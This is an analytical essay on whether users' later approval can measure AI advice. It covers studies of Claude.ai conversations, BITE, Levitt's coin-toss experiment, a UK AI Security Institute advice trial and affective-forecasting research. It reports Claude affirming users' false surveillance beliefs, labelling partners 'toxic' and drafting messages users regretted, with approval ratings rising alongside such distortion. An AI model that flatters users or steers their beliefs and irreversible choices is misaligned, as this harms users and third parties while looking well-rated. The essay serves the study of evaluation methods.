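The action users regretted was often sending a message that Claude had drafted or helped them write. They sent these messages to romantic interests, former partners and relatives, and came back upset. Some said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Some reported that the other person had rejected or blocked them, and others that the message had damaged a relationship or escalated a conflict.

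Some users adopted false beliefs, for example that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They acted on these beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages and preparing public announcements. Several lost money or got into legal trouble. Even so, most still expressed belief rather than regret, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

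Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. The classifier counted a distorted action only if the user regretted or disowned it, so these users' regrets are expected and don't show that people who send AI-written messages usually regret them. The result for beliefs is more informative because the classifier did not require those users to be satisfied, and most didn't object even though they could have.

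A likely reason is that the two groups learned different things from what followed. Someone who has been blocked knows that the message went badly, but someone who accuses a neighbour of spying can take the neighbour's later avoidance as further proof. Sharma and colleagues describe users who treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof too, building theories that no evidence could refute. A hindsight score would record these users as satisfied, most reliably when they were most completely deceived.

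Moral advice can produce the same result without involving conspiracies. In one common pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude whether they or their partners were in the wrong. Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and some left on its advice. If the label was unfair, a user who has cut off contact is unlikely to find out. She may say a year later, perhaps rightly, that leaving was the best decision of her life, but that doesn't show whether Claude described her partner accurately.

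The count of zero for value judgements is not reassuring, partly because of how the rules define genuine learning. In 7,883 conversations, Claude had become a moral arbiter to a moderate or severe degree, and users almost always asked for its verdicts and rarely challenged them. The rules treat a new moral view as genuine learning if the user has thought it through and feels that it is their own. That is sensible, because people do learn from advice, but it means the classifier cannot detect a change in values so thorough that the new ones feel authentic. Experiments on how AI advice changes moral views, described in a later section, do not depend on the person noticing the change.

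### What silence can hide

The researchers treat their counts as a probable lower bound. A user who regrets following the advice may never return to the chatbot, or may return without mentioning it. They also examined each conversation in isolation, and the rules required regret about something the chatbot said "in this conversation", so a user who opened a new chat to complain about last week's advice would probably not have counted.

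We can write the number of detected regrets as

D = N × r × s × c,

where N is the number of conversations in which users handed over a decision, r is the share that led to regret, s is the share of those in which the user said so in the same conversation, and c is the share of those statements that the classifier caught. The study gives D and N but not the other three. It found moderate or severe handing over of actions in 13,172 conversations. If all of the roughly 270 detected cases came from these, then r × s × c is about 2%. The actual rate of regret depends on how much of it reached the researchers:

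| Share of regret that was voiced and caught (s × c) | Implied rate of regret (r) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 41% |

Counting silence as endorsement, as the first row assumes, would give a hindsight score of 98%. By the arithmetic for missing answers, the true endorsement rate could be anywhere from zero to 98%, because nobody counted the users who were glad they had listened.

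Not knowing s also makes it hard to compare chatbots. Suppose 20% of one chatbot's users regret its advice and 5% of those say so, while 10% of another's regret it and 30% of those say so. Complaints then come from 1% of the first chatbot's users and 3% of the second's. The first chatbot looks better despite causing twice as much regret, perhaps only because its unhappy users left. Whether users report back also depends on how soon the consequences appear. A text message can get an angry reply within minutes, while the conversation is still open. If the bookkeeper's employer punishes her for reporting the fraud, the punishment may come months later, when she has little reason to look for the old chat.

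*Feedback by Design* (2026) argues that a thumbs-down button or a text box is not enough by itself, and that the chatbot also has to help users put their feedback into words. Someone who has followed bad moral advice may need that help more than most, because she first has to work out whether the advice was wrong or things just turned out badly.

### Thumbs up after the harm

Claude's users can already rate its replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on a separate set of 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% were rated positively. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share of positive ratings was higher among interactions with a moderate or severe risk.

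Most of those ratings resemble immediate approval. The more interesting ones come from conversations in which the harm had happened before the user gave a rating. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, and had declared their conviction or acted on it, again had an above-average share of positive ratings.

The share of positive ratings was well below average in conversations where users had taken actions they regretted. This shows that people can rate a chatbot lower once they recognize that it misled them. But the classifier selected these conversations partly because users expressed regret, which nearly guarantees low ratings. The researchers also report low ratings for distorted value judgements, but this evidence is weaker still because they had no confirmed example on which to check the classifier.

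The ratings have other limits. Users chose whether to leave one, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and the analysis applies each rating to the whole conversation. Still, if users disliked being told what to think or do, we would expect some sign of it in the ratings, and there is none until they regret the result.

The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The share of rated interactions with a moderate or severe risk of distortion also rose over the whole period. The researchers don't claim that either rise caused the other. Approval may have risen because better models pleased more people or because the mix of users leaving ratings changed. But anyone at the company who tracked only the approval rate would have seen steady improvement.

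This kind of approval does not carry over directly into a trained chatbot. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during a chatbot's training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model's scores to choose among them. Choosing more selectively did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the scores did not reflect users' apparent preference for such replies, but they did not counteract it either.

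### Asking the same people again

Most of these gaps arise because nobody surveyed the users. BITE, the browser extension behind *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collects ratings from its users twice. It runs in Chrome alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. When a conversation falls under one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or relationships, a pop-up prompts the user to rate the answer on several five-point scales. BITE then scans the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording. When it finds one, it shows the user the original exchange and collects the ratings again.

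A research team at the University of Notre Dame tried this for two weeks with eight people aged 18 to 34. Five were students, and the others were a teaching assistant, a realtor and an IT consultant. BITE captured 182 conversations and collected both sets of ratings for 71 of them, an average of 44 hours apart.

| Dimension | Ratings that fell | Ratings that rose | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
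| Relevance | 36 | 18 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Participants changed their minds most often about relevance and trust, but clarity ratings fell furthest on average. Ratings became less favourable on all five dimensions, including harmfulness, as participants rated the answers more harmful the second time.

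Only the fall in trust reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the p-values appear to rest on little data. Clarity fell in 29 of the 71 pairs of ratings and rose in none, which would be almost impossible by chance if the pairs were independent. Yet the p-value for clarity is 0.068, about what one would expect if the test compared a handful of people instead of 71 conversations. With five tests, the chance of at least one p-value falling below 0.05 by luck is about 23% if the tests are independent. The result is a reason to run a larger study, and the researchers call their findings exploratory.

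The interviews help explain why users changed their ratings. The realtor had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues with complete confidence. She lowered her rating after one of them told her that the policy had been repealed. The teaching assistant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several papers and raised his ratings for accuracy and relevance. Both had checked a factual claim against another source, so neither case shows how someone would reassess a judgement about what they owed another person.

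Homework also made up 69% of the conversations, and relationships came up less often than travel, at 5.8%. Two weeks is too short to see the consequences of most serious decisions. The researchers add that they can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a result was. The repeated surveys may also have changed the answers. One participant said they had made her more aware of how readily chatbots affirm people, and more sceptical as a result.

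### Advice that leaves no trace

The email that triggers BITE's second question doesn't show that anyone acted on the advice. The researchers say so plainly, although elsewhere they describe the later ratings as coming after participants had acted. A shop's newsletter could in principle trigger the question for someone who had bought nothing.

The matching rule also works against long conversations and advice to do nothing. BITE counts the distinct words that the email and the conversation share, divides by the number of distinct words across both, and requires a result above 0.5. If a conversation contains 300 distinct words and the email 100, the result is only 100/300, or 0.33, even when every word of the email appears in the conversation. A short email can therefore never match a long conversation, and people are likely to discuss a difficult moral choice at length. Advice to do nothing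 is the least likely to produce a match. If a chatbot tells the bookkeeper to keep quiet and she does, there may be no email about it.

A company could ask every user about the advice after a fixed delay. That would reach many of the people who never return on their own, though some would ignore the question. It would help less with people who never notice that the advice misled them, since they would sincerely approve of it. The question could also expose users' private matters, because someone else might see a reminder such as "Last month you asked whether to report your friend" on a shared computer. Even in BITE's small trial, one participant found the research "a bit personal".

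Even if everyone were asked, it would still be unclear what their regret was about. By the time the bookkeeper answers, she may have taken advice from her sister and a lawyer as well as the chatbot. The classifiers on Claude.ai counted her regret only if she connected it to the chatbot herself, and people may judge that connection poorly. BITE's participants also filled in a daily survey about their chatbot use. At several points they reported that the chatbot influenced their thinking less, though they kept acting on its recommendations about as much as before. If people can follow advice without feeling influenced by it, some will later regret what they did and blame only themselves. Others will blame the chatbot for something they would have done anyway. People's own accounts can't separate these cases, so a comparison group is needed.

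## Advice assigned at random and followed up for months

People who take a piece of advice usually differ from people who don't, and that difference alone can make the advice look good. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people to report a colleague's fraud. Of the 50 with supportive managers, 40 report it, but only 10 of the 50 with hostile managers do. A year later, whether or not they reported the fraud, 90% of the people with supportive managers approve of how they handled it, compared with 30% of those with hostile managers. Approval is then 78% among people who followed the advice and 42% among those who ignored it, a gap of 36 points, even though following the advice didn't affect anyone's approval.

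Random assignment avoids this. If researchers toss a coin to decide who is advised to report and who is advised to wait, both groups will have roughly the same mix of managers. In this example, both would have about 60% approval, and the researchers would correctly conclude that the advice had no effect on approval. They have to compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including people who ignored the advice, because dropping those people would bring the original problem back.

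### A coin as the adviser

In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt used a simulated coin toss to assign people advice about real decisions. In January 2013 he opened a website for people who were struggling to decide. Visitors picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", or wrote their own. They recorded how happy they were and how likely they thought they were to make the change, then tossed the coin. In Levitt's shorthand, heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant not making it for at least that long.

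The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 42 about adopting a child. Levitt used outsiders' ratings to class ten questions as important, including these three. The less important ones included diets, tattoos and facial hair. He surveyed people two and six months later, reminding them of their question but not of how the coin had landed. He received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. The number fell partly because he stopped collecting data before 3,655 people were due their second survey.

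Advice from a coin toss is useful for this purpose because it comes without reasons, so people can't end up approving of it because an adviser flattered them or taught them a new way to judge the result.

At two months, about 63% of respondents had acted in line with the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to report a change than people who got tails. The gap was 36 points for less important decisions and 11 points for important ones. By six months the overall gap had narrowed to 21 points, partly because some people in the tails group had made the change anyway.

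### Comparing by choice and by coin

Comparing people who made a change with people who didn't would have the same flaw as the fraud example. The people who changed were younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be married, and they probably also differed in ways Levitt had not measured. Comparing the heads group with the tails group avoids this flaw because chance alone decided who was in each group.

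However, most people in the heads group behaved as they would have after tails, which dilutes any effect of changing. An instrumental-variable estimate corrects for this by dividing the difference in results by the difference in behaviour:

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

Six months after the coin toss, among people facing important decisions, the heads group was only about 0.24 points happier than the tails group on a ten-point scale. But the coin had changed the behaviour of only about 11.2% of people. If they account for the whole difference, they gained an average of about 2.15 points (0.24/0.112). The estimate applies only to people undecided enough for a coin to sway them, and those who would have quit or stayed regardless might have fared quite differently.

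The table gives both comparisons for important decisions. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

| Outcome | Changers minus non-changers | Estimated effect of changing, using the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness at two months (1–10) | +0.78 | +0.55 (−0.4 to 1.5) |
| Happiness at six months (1–10) | +1.01 | +2.15 (0.9 to 3.4) |
| Made the correct decision, at two months (0–1) | +0.15 | +0.46 (0.29 to 0.62) |
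| Would decide the same way again, at two months (0–1) | +0.03 | +0.29 (0.12 to 0.45) |
| Better off than at the toss, at six months (0–1) | +0.15 | +0.41 (0.19 to 0.63) |

Comparing people who chose to change with people who didn't can overstate or understate the effect of changing. Across all decisions at two months, people who had changed were 0.45 points happier than people who hadn't, but the coin-based estimate of the effect was only 0.04. On whether they had made the correct decision, the comparison by choice gave an estimate of 0.17, while the coin-based estimate was 0.33. Researchers therefore can't correct an ordinary comparison of people who followed advice and people who didn't by reducing the difference by a standard amount.

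The coin-based estimate assumes that the toss affected people only by changing what they did. But someone who gets heads on leaving a partner, and stays, may have new doubts about the relationship. Because the calculation divides by 0.112, it multiplies any such side effect by about nine. If getting heads lowered happiness by 0.05 points in this way, the estimate would be too low by about 0.45 points.

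### What a hindsight score alone would have shown

Levitt's questions about the decision come close to measuring hindsight endorsement. At two months he asked people whether they had made the correct decision, and whether they would make the same one again if they could go back. He did not repeat either question at six months, so the study doesn't show whether endorsement lasted, though it does measure lasting happiness.

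He scored a yes as 1, a no as 0 and anything else as 0.5. Across all decisions, answers averaged 0.59 on whether people had made the correct decision and 0.85 on whether they would make the same one again. The correlation between the same person's two answers about the same choice was only 0.28. Asking only the second question would have made people seem much more content with their choices.

The 0.85 would also have made the coin's advice look good, even though that advice was given without any knowledge of the recipients. Multiplying the effect of changing (0.235) by the difference in behaviour between the heads and tails groups (0.249) gives an estimated gap of about 0.06 between their scores, so the heads group, which was advised to change, would average roughly 0.88 and the tails group 0.82. An evaluator who saw only the heads group might credit the advice to change with the whole 0.88,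 when people who received the opposite advice were nearly as content. A later section describes similar approval of either outcome among women who obtained or were denied an abortion.

For less important decisions, making a change raised the "correct decision" score by 0.29 but had no detectable effect on happiness at either survey. For example, people who tried to break a bad habit because of the coin toss were more likely to think they had decided correctly. Yet according to friends and relatives, only 21% of those who reported trying had broken the habit by two months. It's reasonable to endorse an attempt that failed, and a moral adviser might deserve credit for encouraging one. But a hindsight score would not distinguish people who approved because the advice worked from people who were glad to have tried.

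### Who replied, and what their friends reported

About 64% of tosses led to at least one completed survey from the person who made them. Before the toss, Levitt also invited everyone to name a friend or relative, and about 30% did. He surveyed these friends and relatives too, which gave him some information about people who had stopped replying.

For important decisions, Levitt found that satisfied people who had made a change were the most likely to reply. Among people whose friends rated them happier than average at six months, 82% of those who had changed completed the survey, compared with 69% of those who hadn't. Among the less happy, the figures were 69% and 64%. The samples are small and the pattern could be chance, but Levitt calculates that it would exaggerate the apparent benefit of changing by about 20% when people are compared by what they chose to do. Hindsight scores for bold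 advice may therefore be too high when many people don't reply.

Comparing the heads and tails groups is less vulnerable to differences in who replied, because happier people were more likely to reply in both groups. Happiness would distort the comparison only if it affected replies differently after heads than after tails. Among the happier people at six months, 77% of the heads group and 75% of the tails group replied. Among the less happy, 66% of the heads group and 63% of the tails group replied.

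People were also somewhat more likely to reply if they had followed the coin. Levitt thinks this could account for about a fifth of the coin's measured influence on important decisions at two months, and 25–30% at six months. Some may have claimed to follow the coin when they hadn't. At two months, 61% said they had followed it, while according to their friends, 57% had.

Friends broadly confirmed the reports of happiness. At six months, people who had made an important change rated themselves 1.34 points happier than those who hadn't, and friends' ratings showed a gap of 1.41 points. This makes it unlikely that people deliberately exaggerated to the researcher, though they may have told their friends the same story they told themselves. Levitt says he regrets not asking the friends whether the decision had been correct, so there is no outside check on the answers most like hindsight endorsements.

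### Should undecided people choose change?

In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from Oxford University Press, Levitt draws on these results to recommend that people who can't decide "choose the action that represents a change".

The evidence for individual decisions is weaker than this rule suggests. Among the important questions, only quitting a job and ending a relationship showed clear gains in happiness at six months. The estimated gain from quitting a job was 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, but the true effect is probably much smaller, because someone who starts at the average of about 7 can't gain that much. The estimate was almost exactly zero for going back to school and negative for having a child and for quitting smoking, all with wide margins of error.

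The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited many of them through *Freakonomics*, his popular economics brand, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All were willing to consult a coin about decisions in their lives. Having such a sample mostly affects how much the coin could influence people's decisions, but it could also affect how much they benefited from changing if they tended to wait too long before acting. Levitt replies that people who had waited too long should have felt better soon after changing, and he found no clear gain in happiness at two months.

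The rule is even riskier as moral advice. Some of the decisions Levitt studied, such as leaving a partner or having a child, can raise serious moral questions, but he did not set out to test moral advice. He measured how the decision turned out for the person who tossed the coin. Nobody surveyed the partners who were left, so a breakup that made the coin tosser happier and their partner miserable would count in favour of leaving.

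### A trial of chatbot advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which the adviser could give reasons. The researchers recruited 2,302 UK residents who were broadly representative of the population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight of these, the chatbot discussed a personal problem. These eight versions differed in how much the instructions stressed safety, how specific the advice should be and whether the chatbot knew the person's details. The ninth was a control conversation about hobbies or interests.

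Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants completed a second session. The researchers paid at least £18 an hour for it, up from £12 for the first, whereas Levitt had offered extra podcast material as an incentive. With 5% of replies missing, the possible values of a yes-or-no score span only five percentage points, depending on how the missing participants would have answered.

Of the people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% reported following its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher, and more than 60% followed advice that a model had rated as high-stakes.

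The personal conversations did not leave people feeling better than the hobby conversations. On a combined score from several well-being questionnaires, the advice group did slightly worse immediately afterwards, by 0.09. By the second session the difference was 0.02, which could be chance. About 6–8% of people in each condition crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety, so the averages don't seem to hide a group harmed by the advice.

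In the second session, participants also answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On a five-point scale, people who had followed personal advice gave ratings one point higher than people who hadn't, and the gap was almost the same, 0.98 points, among people who had talked about hobbies. Without this control group, the results would have looked like good evidence for the chatbot, because three-quarters of users had followed its advice and they reported more benefit than the rest. Well-being also improved more among followers than non-followers in both groups.

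These gaps may reflect the kind of person who follows advice. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and improve for other reasons, or that some people report following advice and improving because they think the researchers expect it. The wording of the question may also contribute. It's unclear what someone who followed no advice means by rating "the advice you followed", and a low rating may just mean they followed none.

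The trial compares advice about personal problems with a friendly conversation that also contained advice, which served as the control, so it doesn't show how either group would have fared without a chatbot. It also covers only one conversation with one model, and the researchers filtered out replies that an automated check flagged as harmful.

Feeling no better doesn't show that the advice was wrong, either. Some participants may well have brought moral problems, since one of the introductory questions about relationships was whether they had hurt others in ways they might regret. Someone who then apologized to a sister might feel worse for weeks and still think the advice was right. The trial had no question that would have recorded this, and its analysis groups conversations by topic without separating the moral ones.

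### What a trial of moral advice would need

More recent work has lengthened contact with the chatbot but has not closed this gap. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They randomly varied whether the chatbot used earlier conversations, an intake survey or no information about the user. They asked about regret, but only regret at having disclosed information to the chatbot. The final survey came straight after the fifth conversation, too early for anyone to judge the results of ending or repairing a relationship.

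A direct test would recruit people who are undecided about a moral choice, assign them different advice at random, and ask all of them months later whether the advice was right. It might need a very large sample. Suppose advice to report a fraud raises the share of people who report it by 11 points, the same effect the coin had on important decisions, and reporting raises endorsement by 20 points among the people whose behaviour the advice changes. The two groups' hindsight scores would then differ by only 2.2 points. With endorsement around 60%, researchers would need about 7,800 replies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a persuasive chatbot raised the share by 50 points, the scores would differ by 10 points and about 380 replies per group would be enough.

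The chatbot's persuasiveness makes the trial cheaper but its result harder to interpret. Random assignment would show that the advice caused the extra approval, but the chatbot, unlike Levitt's coin, could have gained some of that approval by changing the values people judge by, as with the bookkeeper who learns to put loyalty first. The researchers could partly guard against this by also surveying the owners and colleagues in both groups, who live with the consequences but never heard the advice.

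## How people expect to feel about a decision and how they do feel

Asking people at the outset how they expect to feel later about their choice would be faster and much cheaper than following them for months after they take advice. Psychologists call this kind of prediction affective forecasting, and they have often compared people's forecasts with the feelings they later report. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, concludes that people are good at predicting whether an event will make them feel better or worse but tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be. Researchers use the term impact bias for overestimating either the strength or the duration of future feelings.

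### Predicting life after a tenure decision

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) studied the bias among academics at the University of Texas at Austin. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in general at various times over ten years if the university gave them tenure (a permanent post) and if it refused. Another 67 people, who had received their decisions within the previous ten years, reported their current happiness.

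| Average happiness (1–7) | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| First five years, tenure granted | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| First five years, tenure refused | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Next five years, tenure granted | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Next five years, tenure refused | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected to be about 2.5 points less happy over the first five years if they were refused than if they succeeded. Among people who had received their decision in the previous five years, the gap was only about 0.5 points, which could be chance. The forecasts for the following five years were about right.

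This famous result rests on replies from only seven people who had been denied tenure in the previous five years. Their answers varied so much that an approximate 95% interval for their average runs from 2.9 to 6.5, which includes the forecast of 3.42. In the researchers' own test, which pools the variation in both groups, the difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The forecasts and the reported feelings also came from different people. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the academics who would mind being denied tenure most may work hardest to avoid it, so those who are denied may mostly be people who mind less.

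Their next study avoided that problem by questioning the same people twice. They approached 57 voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, which George W. Bush won, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Before the result, supporters of his opponent, Ann Richards, predicted that a month after a Bush victory their general happiness would be 4.07 out of 7. It was 5.33, slightly higher than before the election.

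### Making the best of a bad result

Gilbert and colleagues think people recover faster than they expect partly because they reinterpret bad results. Someone whose fiancé leaves may come to see that he was never right for her. The researchers call such habits the psychological immune system, and the failure to foresee their effects immune neglect. They argue that the system usually works unnoticed, because an excuse that we recognize as an excuse no longer comforts us. It also responds only to bad events. This fits their first three studies, in which people clearly overestimated how long they would feel bad but barely overestimated how long they would feel good.

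The Texas voters' opinions changed as well as their mood. Before the election, Richards supporters rated how good a governor Bush would be at 2.93 out of 7, and they expected to give him the same rating a month after he won. They gave him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor can't explain the rise, though the end of the campaign's attacks on him might account for some of it. This result is still the most relevant to hindsight endorsement, because these voters had revised their judgement of how good an outcome was once they were stuck with it.

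Two laboratory experiments varied how easily people could explain a bad event away. In one, students learned that they had the dullest of three personality types. Some heard that a computer program had made the classification, and others that two experienced clinicians had agreed on it. Among students who thought well of themselves, those classified by the computer averaged 5.31 out of 7 for happiness five minutes later, compared with 3.80 for those classified by the clinicians. Students who only predicted their reactions didn't expect to feel any better after the computer's classification than after the clinicians'. Some of these groups had as few as five people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

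The other experiment is closer to a moral case. Women at the University of Virginia read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a collapsing playpen. In one version, the parents had bought a recommended model and the babysitter had left the room for two minutes. In the other, the playpen came from a garage sale and the babysitter had watched soap operas for an hour. On a nine-point scale, fear and worry rose by 1.34 points among readers of the first version but by 0.12 among readers of the second. Women who read a summary and predicted how they would feel expected a rise of more than 2 points from either version.

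Gilbert and colleagues conclude that having someone to blame made the death less upsetting. But the baby in the second version also had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, which may have affected readers' reactions too. If blame does help people recover, an adviser can improve its later ratings by telling users that someone else was at fault. Claude often did this by calling users' partners "toxic", whether or not the label was fair.

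### Choices people can and cannot reverse

If people reinterpret mainly what they can't change, they should grow fonder of a final choice than of one they can still reverse. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested this with 64 Harvard students who were learning to develop photographs. Each student took twelve pictures of meaningful things at Harvard, printed two and gave up one print. A randomly chosen half could swap the prints over the next few days. The others learned before choosing that their decision would be final.

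Some students then predicted how strongly they would prefer the print they had kept, and others lived with the print and later reported their actual preference. The forecasters expected that being able to swap would make no difference. But the preference for the kept print grew more among students whose choice was final than among students who could change their minds (p = 0.03). A similar difference remained about six days after the chance to swap had expired, though it fell just short of statistical significance.

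The researchers analysed reports from only 25 students who had lived with their choice. They left out the one student who swapped. She was presumably among the least satisfied, so including her would probably have strengthened the result. A more serious concern is that students who knew their choice was final may have chosen more carefully.

A second experiment dealt with this by revealing the rule only after people had chosen. Participants ranked nine art posters and picked one of the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter then told them either that they could exchange it within a month or that they couldn't. Fifteen minutes later, people who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, while those who could did not. When Gilbert and Ebert described the experiment to another 89 students, 66.3% preferred the version that allowed exchanges, in which people had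 ended up less satisfied.

### Predicting regret

Regret is closer to judging a decision than liking a poster is, and people seem to mispredict some of it for the same reason. In *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson, 2004), students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly winning a contest than after clearly losing it. In three further studies, subway riders made the same mistake about narrowly and clearly missing a train. They also overestimated how much more they would blame themselves for the narrow miss. The researchers suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realize.

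These studies are about how much a narrow margin affects regret. People could misjudge that effect and still predict their overall level of regret quite well. Later evidence on overall regret is mixed. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007), people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation after making fairly high offers felt less regret than they had predicted. But students who received better marks than expected had, if anything, slightly underpredicted their regret, although they had overpredicted their joy. It would therefore be wrong to assume that people always exaggerate how much they will regret a choice.

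### Did the questions create the error?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual method makes people look worse at predicting their feelings than they are. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". After the event, researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning what happened. Levine and colleagues suspected that forecasters, with the event fresh in their minds, took the question to be about their feelings towards that event. If so, the predictions and the later reports would measure different feelings.

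To test this, they followed 394 students who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Like the much smaller Texas study, this one questioned the same people before and after. Three weeks before the vote, the students imagined an Obama victory. Half predicted how happy they would be in general, and half predicted how happy they would be about his election. The two halves gave almost identical forecasts. Obama supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9, and McCain supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

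How accurate these forecasts looked depended on what people were asked after the election. Among McCain supporters asked about their general happiness, the forecasts were too gloomy by 1.44 standard deviations. Among those asked how happy they were about Obama's election, the forecasts were off by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Obama supporters overestimated their general happiness by 0.48 standard deviations but slightly underestimated their happiness about the result.

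The correlation between forecasts and later feelings was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one. The 0.89 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it combines both camps, whose forecasts differed by more than 4 points on average. Even if people knew only which side they were on, a gap that large would produce a correlation of roughly 0.5, assuming later ratings were about as spread out as the forecasts.

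In another study, Levine and colleagues asked 99 students the general question and then checked how they had understood it. Between 75% and 81%, depending on the wording of the check, said they thought it was about their feelings towards the election result. Clarifying the question also made forecasts less extreme. Students predicting their general happiness after a disappointing exam grade gave an average of 4.33 out of 9 with the usual wording, and 5.14 if they had first answered a separate question about how they would feel about the grade.

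Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied mainly to a meta-analysis of earlier forecasting studies, which appeared in the same paper as the new experiments. They objected that it left out contradictory studies, misclassified others and combined conditions designed to produce opposite effects. They also proposed that the new experiments could be explained by focalism, the tendency to concentrate on one event and forget everything else that will be going on. People who expect an event to dominate their lives might therefore read a general question as a question about the event.

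Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that students who rated the election as more important were not noticeably more likely to misread the question. They also repeated part of the playpen experiment. Forecasters expected to feel 4.92 on a nine-point scale of bad feeling. Readers averaged 4.33 immediately after the story, 3.41 if they first answered two questions about how well written and engaging it was, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. The gap between the forecast and the immediate reaction could be due to chance. Levine and colleagues think the questions and the video took readers' minds off the death, whereas Wilson and Gilbert think people are still dwelling on such an event so soon afterwards. The averages don't show which explanation is right.

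The two sides' estimates from the earlier studies differ. For specific questions asked immediately after an event, Levine and colleagues estimated an average bias of about zero, while Wilson and Gilbert recoded the studies and estimated half a standard deviation. For specific questions asked later, the estimates were 0.37 and 0.53, respectively. Each figure comes from only about seven studies. Even under Wilson and Gilbert's coding, the bias is larger when researchers ask about general happiness after a delay.

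Both sides also agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. They disagree about how well people predict their feelings about the event itself, and the election study favours Levine and colleagues on this point. Levine and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling (2012), which found an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and later feelings across 16 studies. With a correlation that low, forecasts are little help in predicting who will end up happier than others.

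### Why predicted endorsement is a poor substitute

Suppose an evaluator asks the bookkeeper how happy she would be a year after reporting her friend. She'll probably picture the investigation and the silent lunches and predict misery, even though she may seldom think about them by then. People overestimate the effects of bad events much more than those of good ones, so scores based on such forecasts would unfairly favor advisers who tell people to leave things alone over those who recommend something painful, such as confessing, apologizing or reporting a fraud.

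The evaluator could instead ask how she would feel *about having reported him*. If Levine and colleagues are right, her answer would be more accurate. But the forecasters in these experiments knew which event to imagine, such as an Obama victory or a refusal of tenure. The bookkeeper doesn't know whether the firm will recover its money or whether her colleagues will turn against her. She could correctly predict how she would feel about each possibility and still be wrong about her eventual verdict because she expected the wrong outcome. So the evaluator has a reason to wait and see whether she endorses the advice, even if the impact bias turns out to be small.

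Simulated hindsight solves only part of this problem. A rater who reads that the office has stopped speaking to the bookkeeper knows what happened, but still has to imagine what a year of it is like. A language model trained on what people write about their fears might overestimate the distress much as they do.

### Advice that closes off alternatives

Waiting a year to ask the bookkeeper also distorts her answer, because by then she has got used to what she did. Suppose two advisers give equally good advice, which 70% of each one's recipients would endorse on its merits alone. The first tends to recommend irreversible steps, such as going to the auditor or cutting off a relative, while the second recommends steps that leave other options open, such as talking to the friend first. If another 10% of the first adviser's recipients come to accept their choice only because it is final, the first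 adviser scores 80% and the second 70%. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it to push people into irreversible decisions.

Random assignment would not remove this advantage, because the first adviser's advice would cause the extra approval by leaving people unable to reverse their decision. A longer delay might not help either, since the photography students' preferences hardly changed after they could no longer swap.

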